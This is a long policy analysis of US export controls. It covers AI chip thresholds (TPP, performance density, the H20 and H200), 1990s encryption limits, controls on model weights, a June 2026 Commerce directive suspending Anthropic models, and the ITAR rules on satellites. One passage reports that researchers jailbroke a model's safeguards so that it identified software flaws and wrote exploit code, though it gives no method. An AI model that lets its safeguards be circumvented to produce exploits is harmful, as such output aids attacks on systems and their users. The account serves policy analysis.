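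The weights improved comparisons between designs, but processors kept getting faster. The limit had reached 29 weighted teraflops by 2022 and was about to rise to 70. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops soon, more than twice what the 2006 limit allowed for a whole computer. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) repeated an old complaint that the president had not fully addressed what Congress required.

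Adjusted peak performance suited weapons simulation better than AI. Developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and are much faster to compute with, and the measure does not count those calculations.

### The 2022 limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States applied a threshold to individual chips. One reason, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), was that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions. The bureau later said it chose a threshold over simply screening buyers because China's policy of merging military and civilian industry had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian ends.

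A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both, since it performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second.

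The limit on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was meant to address clusters. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection without reducing the computing speed. It sold China the A800, an A100 with a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China* reports that the Chinese version, the H800, lost about half of its interconnect performance, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used it.

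Slower connections between chips lengthened training, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time in *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*, but programmers could reduce the loss by making chips communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security had already abandoned the interconnect limit. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some uncontrolled chips could provide nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

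### TPP and performance density

The October 2023 rule kept the figure of 4,800 but defined it more carefully. Commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operation", so the bureau replaced the old calculation with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts these as two operations. Chip makers usually do the same in their published speeds, so TPP is normally the published speed times the bit length. If a chip runs at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

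The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only silicon made with the more advanced types of transistor counts towards the area. The bureau added this measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a designer divided a chip with a TPP of 15,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,975, far below 4,800, but the density would still be almost 20. The table gives the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

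| Class | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice, then a 25-day review |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice, then a 25-day review |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is exempt at any density. A designer could therefore avoid the controls by dividing the same chip into ten instead of eight, but the buyer would have to link the ten chips and would lose some of their combined speed.

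Chips for games and other consumer products are exempt from the limits if their TPP is below 4,800. The bureau wrote this exemption so that the rule would not cover more and more consumer chips as they improved. A few had already passed 4,800, including Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300. The rule made these chips eligible for the notice procedure instead of presuming refusal.

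The rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries where the bureau feared diversion. For most of these, officials presume approval unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an arms embargo. This arrangement is a simpler version of the old country tiers. A separate end-use control covers clusters by restricting supplies to any Chinese supercomputer above a certain computing power. One commenter noted that a Chinese operator could quietly enlarge an installation after the sale, so an exporter might comply in good faith and still supply a supercomputer.

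### One chip above the line and one below

By Nvidia's figures, the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a die of 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and its density is that figure divided by 814, or about 19.4. Both are more than three times their respective limits.

Nvidia then made the H20 for the Chinese market. It uses a die of the same size but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip with that TPP. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or a notice.

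| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's calculating power, but it has more memory and reads it faster. Memory bandwidth matters a lot when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip must reread the model's stored values for each piece of text it produces. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, just as MTOPS had left out memory speed.

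### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, so officials were again measuring how fast chips move data. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed itself and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and reportedly discouraged companies from buying it.

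President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra reports. The H200 has the calculating power of an H100 and much more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect from 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a licence, but if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials had set the limit just above a named product, much as they did for the 32-processor server in 2002.

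To qualify for this treatment, an applicant has to accept these conditions:

- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there.
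- The buyer may not be a military user, and must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers.
- The applicant must list remote users in China and seven other countries, a condition aimed at rented computing.

Sales from other countries still face a presumption of refusal, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where a separate proclamation placed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

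Unlike a limit on each chip, the volume cap restricts how many chips a country can combine into clusters. But it is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China, with the calculating power of about 3.3 million H20s. The cap is based on shipments since the product's launch, so it will stop growing once American customers have moved on to newer chips.

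China may not want Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" them, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents in January that the chips could not enter the country.

### Leaks and costs

Critics argue that thresholds of this kind are futile. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, studied Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, and the model matched or beat leading open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several standard tests. Gupta and colleagues checked the training code and found that Tencent had used fairly recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but they could not tell which ones, so the only evidence that they were H20s is Tencent's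 statement.

They credit software techniques. Tencent divided the model into specialised parts, only some of which process any given piece of text. It used 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, which can make training up to 2.5 times faster than using 32-bit numbers throughout. It also spread the model across many chips with a free Microsoft program that reduces the time the chips spend waiting for each other.

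The case shows that a strong model is possible on chips below the limit. It doesn't show that the limit did not hinder Tencent, because Gupta and colleagues do not report how many H20s the company used, for how long, or what the same work would have taken on H100s. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but this cannot refer to TPP, since a chip with three-quarters of the H100's TPP would have needed a licence.

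Judging roughly from the specifications, a buyer needs nearly seven H20s to match the calculating power of one H100, and therefore nearly seven times as much silicon. An H20 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700, so the seven use almost four times as much electricity. Connecting more chips also wastes more time. The actual disadvantage may be smaller, because chips rarely run at their theoretical peak and the H20's fast memory helps. However, Chinese companies' efforts to get better chips suggest that the disadvantage is real. Gupta and colleagues report that the companies stockpiled these chips before each new restriction, used subsidiaries and illegal markets to get them, and rented them through cloud services.

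Software improvements also help developers who have better chips, so they do not by themselves close the gap between rivals, but they do reduce what a fixed limit can prevent. If better software doubled the useful work of every chip each year, a sevenfold disadvantage in computing power would delay a particular achievement by less than three years.

Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects the new limits to fail as the MTOPS limits did, because buyers will combine weaker chips, officials will have to keep changing the numbers, and China will build a stronger industry of its own. The first two have happened. But unlike the MTOPS limits, the 4,800 figure did not rise with the market. A commenter on the 2022 rule noted that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had rejected the old policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead in favour of keeping as large a lead as possible. As chips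 improve, a fixed limit holds its targets back further each year, but it also covers more ordinary products and gives Chinese chip makers a larger protected market. The bureau acknowledged that its controls might give Chinese suppliers an opening.

The case for the H200 licences rests partly on that risk, since Chinese firms that can buy American chips have less reason to support local makers. Beijing's reported refusal of the chips suggests that it will go without some advanced chips now in order to build up those makers. If it keeps refusing, China's lawful supply of advanced chips will depend more on how many its own factories can produce than on where Washington sets the export threshold.

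## Exemptions for mass-market goods: encryption

American controls on encryption also had a threshold, based on key length. Officials could raise the limit on computers year after year and still withhold the fastest machines. They could not keep raising the limit on key length in the same way, because a modest increase turned a code they could break into one they could not break.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of 0s and 1s called bits, can read it. If the method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American campaign group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit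 key in 56 hours. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key would take about 12 seconds, and trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10²⁰ years. The permitted key length therefore determined whether American intelligence could read a foreign customer's messages.

### From munition to retail product

For most of the Cold War, the main users of strong encryption were soldiers, spies and diplomats, so the United States put it on its Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. The State Department licensed exports on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market programs for export quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit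 version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using idle computers at his institute and elsewhere.

The government also offered strong encryption on condition that it could get the keys. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and hand it over to investigators with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. Few people bought the phones, and foreign buyers had little reason to want one whose keys US agencies held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow feature and keep the encryption.

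Meanwhile, individuals were testing the munitions rules. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's code in book form, shipped the books to Europe and scanned them back into a computer.

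In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He argued that the licensing rules restrained speech in advance. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the constitution protects source code (the form of a program that people write and read). Neither case ended with a final ruling that struck down the controls.

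The government relaxed its controls in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list, and let firms export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop ways of recovering keys. In late 1998 it dropped that requirement for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks, insurers and some other customers in friendly countries. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. That September the White House said it would allow exports of any key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

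### What replaced the ban

The new system relied on a licence exception that let exporters ship a product to almost any private customer, usually 30 days after submitting it for a one-time technical review. Officials examined the product, which was the same for everyone, instead of millions of buyers. The NSA still received the technical details of what American firms were selling.

| Part of the system | January 2000 | Today |
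|---|---|---|
| Key length | No limit after review | No limit |
| Review of the product | Once, before export | Still required for encryption chips, toolkits, large network equipment and unusual methods; firms classify most other products themselves |
| Reports | Twice a year on many sales | Twice a year for a few sensitive types; a yearly product list for others, but not for most consumer products |
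| Published source code | Exporter tells the government where it is | Notice only if the method is non-standard |
| Foreign government buyers | Licence, unless the product was sold at retail | Licence for the most sensitive types, outside some thirty friendly countries |
| Embargoed destinations | Licence; seven countries | Licence; a shorter list that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea |

Mass-market products face the lightest controls. To qualify, a product must be on general sale to the public from stock, in shops or online. Users must be able to install it without much help from the supplier but not easily change its encryption. Eligibility depends on how a firm sells the product, regardless of how strong the encryption is. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a similar exemption in December 1998, with a 64-bit limit on key length that they removed two years later.

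The settlement did well on two of the three measures of a workable control, trade and suppliers' cooperation, because compliance came to cost suppliers little. It did little to keep strong encryption from hostile users, which its designers had largely stopped trying to do. The government kept some influence over sales of specialised equipment to foreign states, where there are few buyers and a licence officer can learn something about each.

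### Why the limit failed

Five causes worked together, and they matter separately because they don't all apply to AI.

A machine tool seller needs another machine for each new buyer, but software can be copied for free. Once one person had taken a strong encryption program abroad, nobody could get it back, and any number of foreign users could have the same program.

Encryption methods were public, so a competent programmer could write a strong product from the literature. The American government had published its 56-bit standard in 1977, and academic journals had covered the mathematics of key exchange since 1976.

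By 1999, foreign firms were already selling strong encryption. A survey that year, led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong. In 2000, the United States chose a Belgian design as its new national encryption standard. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, lists encryption in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* among the goods for which strict American controls drove buyers to other suppliers.

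The speech cases helped opponents of the controls, though less than people often suppose. The rulings threatened the rules on publishing source code, and the 2000 regulations lifted almost all controls on published code. The rulings would have done less for a company selling finished software, which customers run without reading.

Online commerce probably had the most influence on the politics. A browser and a website use the strongest encryption that both support, so an American shop had to use weak encryption with a customer abroad. Because the limit exposed Americans as well as foreigners, banks and retailers lobbied against it. The damage continued after the rule ended, because programmers had never removed the old export-grade keys. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use them.

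The controls still kept strong encryption out of the default settings of popular products for several years, when intelligence agencies could benefit most. The NSA has not published what it read in that time, so outsiders cannot weigh the intelligence gained against the controls' drawbacks.

### A control on model weights

In January 2025, the United States again tried to control something that can be copied. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule mostly about chips, added a control on the weights of some closed models, meaning models whose developers do not release the weights.

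The control covered model weights that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Exporting them to any country required a licence, which officials would refuse by default (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule also reached weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, but left out open-weight models, which anyone may download. This exclusion resembles the treatment of published encryption code. The practical reason for leaving out open-weight models, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a file once its developer has published it.

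Nobody knows whether licensing model weights would have worked, because the control never operated. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule. A year later GAO, the congressional auditor, decided that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. On that reasoning, the January 2025 rule remained legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, noting that it "has never been enforced". The change also deleted the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

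### The directive of June 2026

Between those two announcements, the Commerce Department restricted an AI model in a different way. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

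Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered "deemed exports", the American legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

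The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

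Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results ordinary. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. The company argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

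The directive's legal basis was also disputed. Lutnick relied on a 2018 power to control emerging technologies and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using those legal grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything, since its weights stayed on servers while customers sent in requests and received answers. Under the bureau's own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to give the bureau power over remote access was pending in Congress. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

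The two sides settled before a court could rule. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI released a new model to a short list of customers that day, at the government's request. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and staff for joint research.

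In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter before a House committee. He said that it was based on a risk evaluation and that such letters, unlike licences, do not need other departments' approval (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers at that centre tested its old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, the case for an emergency order on Fable 5 was weak. The case for one on Mythos 5 is harder to judge, because that model had fewer safeguards and depended on Anthropic's choice of partners.

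Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. With a letter, unlike a published list, the administration can respond immediately to a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure. But Anthropic's competitors could not tell from the letter what would lead the administration to treat them the same way.

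### Chips, weights and access

The causes that undid the encryption limit apply unevenly to AI, depending largely on whether a developer publishes a model's weights or keeps them on its own servers.

| Cause | AI chip | Published weights | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | No | Yes | No, unless someone steals the weights |
| Public methods | Partly; the obstacle is the factory | Largely | Largely; the obstacle is the cost of training |
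| Foreign products | Few makers | Yes | Yes, for the tasks in the Amazon report |
| Protection as speech | No | Arguable | Weaker |
| Need in ordinary commerce | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first cause does not apply to chips, because each one has to be manufactured and only a few factories can do it. Knowing how a chip works is not enough to make one, whereas in the 1990s a programmer who knew how a cipher worked needed little else to implement it.

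The mass-market exemption also suits chips poorly. A thousand copies of an encryption program protect a message no better than one copy, so it made sense to base the exemption only on how the product was sold. Computing power adds up, so a buyer who links a thousand retail graphics cards has much more of it than an ordinary retail customer. The American exemption for consumer chips keeps a performance ceiling, but an exemption based on sales channel would also need a limit on quantity.

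Published weights are the closest match to the encryption of the 1990s, because a developer abroad can download them without anyone's permission and without repeating the training run. At the 10²⁶ operations of the 2025 rule, that run would take 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips almost four months even at their full theoretical speed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control at publication and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Chips are one of these, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run on. The speech argument is less certain here than it was for Bernstein. Judges protected source code partly because programmers read it to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights that way, though researchers do publish them to share their work.

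A developer has more control over a model that runs on its own servers. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, whereas a software company in the 1990s could not withdraw a program already on its customers' disks. The developer can also see how people use the model and block individual requests. But Lutnick's order distinguished users only by nationality, and a company that cannot tell foreigners from Americans can obey such an order only by shutting everyone out. Because a very high share of the model's use is benign, this mostly blocks harmless use.

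The arrangement that followed looks more like the encryption settlement. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and agree on trusted partners who will get it early. Encryption exporters also submitted a product and waited 30 days, but their review was compulsory. The new review is voluntary in name, though Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

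A single review before release is also less effective for an AI model than it was for a cipher. The NSA's reviewers could see the method and the key length, and neither changed after the sale. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5 with the American and British governments before launch, but the Commerce Department still acted on a newly reported jailbreak three days after the launch.

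## Overbroad lists and their repair: satellites

In 1996 the United States moved commercial communications satellites off its Munitions List, as it did with encryption the same year. The State Department's rules for the list, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are much stricter than the Commerce Department's export rules. In 1998 Congress voted to put the satellites back on the list, together with every part made for them, and most of them stayed there until November 2014.

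### Two launch failures in China

A communications satellite relays television, telephone calls and data. The military worry was mainly about the rocket that launches it, because making a space rocket more reliable can also help make a missile more reliable. After a failed launch, the satellite's builder, owner and insurer all want to know the cause, and their engineers may know more than the rocket's makers.

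American firms began using cheap Chinese rockets after 1988. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) recounts that Congress responded to the Tiananmen Square killings by requiring a presidential waiver for each launch, and that armed guards protected the satellites until lift-off. In January 1995 a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American firm Hughes failed. In February 1996 another crashed while carrying Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. An insurance broker then demanded a report on the cause before it would insure more launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, Hughes, Intelsat and European industry, but nobody from the US government.

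The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) reports that the committee disputed the Chinese explanation, named two other possible points of failure and recommended more tests. It also reports that the Pentagon concluded this advice very likely led Chinese engineers to the true cause. The companies involved paid fines totalling $65 million, according to Landry's *Exploring the Effects of International Traffic in Arms Regulations Restrictions on Innovation* (2010). Contact with Chinese engineers also benefited the United States. James Lewis writes for CEPA that dozens of American experts had been able to inspect Chinese rockets and monitor launches.

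The breach concerned advice about a rocket, which the companies' licences did not cover. The Department of State's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) acknowledged that its rules had long required a licence for work on launch failures. The government could therefore have enforced that rule and sent monitors to such meetings. Several members of Congress instead blamed the looser licensing of satellites. A law signed on 17 October 1998 reversed that loosening, with effect from 15 March 1999. The public version of a congressional committee's report on Chinese acquisition of American technology appeared only in 1999, after the law was signed, although later accounts often trace the law to that report.

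The law also took away the president's power to move satellites again. They became the only dual-use goods that a statute required the government to treat as munitions, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

### From the satellite to the bolt

The 1999 rule covered all spacecraft and all "specifically designed or modified" systems, components, parts, accessories and attachments. It also covered satellite fuel, test equipment and ground support equipment.

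Suppose an American firm makes an ordinary steel bolt, and a French satellite builder asks for a slightly longer one to fit its panels. The longer bolt has been modified for a satellite, so it counts as a munition. The firm must register with the State Department, pay a fee and obtain a licence, even though France is an ally. Before its engineers can discuss the design with the French builder, they need a separate approval called a technical assistance agreement. The same rules apply to a maker of solar cells.

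The French builder has a bigger problem, because American jurisdiction over the bolt extends to the finished satellite. The builder needs US permission to deliver that satellite to a customer in Brazil, and cannot send it to China because of the American arms embargo. A part worth a few dollars can give the US government a veto over a sale worth more than $100 million. The builder can avoid this by buying a French bolt, even an expensive one.

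The rules were also hard to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) describes an American firm that turned down a Canadian satellite supplier's order for magnets. The customer said the magnets were not controlled, but the firm could not be sure.

Satellite parts were mostly harmless and went to friendly buyers, so licensing blocked very few sales. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licence applications for satellite parts going to 36 close partner countries. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and another 4 per cent with conditions. The remaining 0.3 per cent, about six applications, included some returned for lack of information.

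### What firms lost

In 2007 the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department published a study of the American space industry. The department had surveyed 274 companies and received 202 replies. The study also used industry and government data to compare the American share of the world market before and after the law. The table shows three measures. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive and carry most television broadcasts.

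| American share of | Up to 1998 | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites | 63% | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% | 66% | 62% |

The American share of new orders fell faster. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, an industry column, reported that American firms won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. Critics of the law gave the most dramatic figures. Breaking Defense cited an estimate that the American share of space commerce fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2008, and an industry association's estimate of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009.

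Companies' own estimates were lower. In the 2007 study, they attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales in 2003–06 to ITAR licensing. This was about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue but equal to 17 per cent of its foreign sales. In a later survey by the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimated losses from all export controls on space products were between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–12. Firms had a reason to exaggerate their losses because they wanted the rules changed, but they could not count lost sales to customers who never approached them.

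Delay and uncertainty did more damage than refusals. Officials denied about 1 per cent of ITAR applications, but the average wait for a technical assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Companies often could not start technical talks or prepare a bid without one. Some large sales also required notice to Congress, which one firm said added at least two months. The State Department was not always slower than Commerce. In 2001 GAO found that it reviewed licence applications of all kinds in 46 days on average, against 50 at Commerce. The move to the Munitions List therefore hurt exporters more by requiring so many more approvals than by slowing each application.

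Complying with export rules cost the smallest class of suppliers 6 to 8 per cent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 per cent for large prime contractors. In 2006 the prime contractors had $16.6 million of foreign sales for each employee who worked on export rules, while the small suppliers had $1.3 million.

It is less clear how many suppliers left the business. One told the Air Force study that it was withdrawing, partly because foreign customers refused to buy goods that needed ITAR licences. In the later survey, 83 organisations said export controls had led them to abandon or change a line of space business, but most had changed it. Only 19 had moved production or research abroad. Employment in the firms surveyed in 2007 had grown by 22 per cent in three years, and none reported layoffs because of export controls. Landry, who interviewed people in the industry and reanalysed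 the survey data, found no significant evidence that ITAR directly harmed innovation.

### Satellites sold as free of American parts

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without parts on the Munitions List. Its buyers could use Chinese rockets, and one of these satellites flew on a Long March in April 2005. The Space Review reported that after the law changed no Chinese operator chose a satellite subject to American export rules. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an American manufacturer complained that foreign competitors could use low-cost Chinese launches but his company could not.

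European governments helped to replace American components. A year-long European Space Agency study of the effects of ITAR led to the redesign of a star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of stars to work out which way a satellite is pointing. The new version used French parts for a function that American ones had performed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, one American supplier said its customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice".

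But State Department investigators found that Spacebus 4000, the best-known and most profitable of the ITAR-free satellites, contained controlled American components whose makers had not obtained licences. One of them, Aeroflex of New York, later paid a fine. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the whole ITAR-free range by 2013. Even a company with a strong commercial reason to avoid American parts found it difficult to do so.

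### Other explanations for the lost share

The market-share figures look like strong evidence against the law, but much of the fall has other causes.

The first difficulty is timing, because the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the order. Most satellites launched in 1999–2001 were therefore ordered before the law took effect. Yet the American share of revenue in those years was already down 11 points, more than half of the total fall. Hoffner adds that most of the satellites behind the high share of 1996–98 were ordered in the early 1990s, when the Munitions List still covered them.

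The telecoms slump also affected the comparison. In the late 1990s American firms built most of the satellites for new networks in low orbits, including Iridium and Globalstar. Both companies went bankrupt, and a rival network, Teledesic, cancelled its plans. Once these American orders ended, the American share would have fallen whatever the export rules. This probably explains why the American share of all communications satellites fell by 19 points but its share of geostationary ones fell by only 10.

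European competition was growing for other reasons too. European governments invested directly in commercial satellite manufacturing, while American support came indirectly through military and civil orders. Some European subsidies were a response to ITAR, however, so they are not an entirely separate cause. Companies in the 2007 study named export controls as the biggest barrier abroad (58 per cent of answers), followed by foreign customers' preference for domestic suppliers (16 per cent). Over roughly the same period, American rocket makers lost half their share of the commercial launch market, mainly because of price, according to the study.

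Exchange rates may also have contributed. The euro fell from about $1.18 at its launch in January 1999 to below $0.85 in late 2000, which made European satellites cheaper in dollars just as American firms were losing orders. By 2008 it had risen to almost $1.60, and the American share recovered soon afterwards. The timing alone does not show how much of the change was due to the currency.

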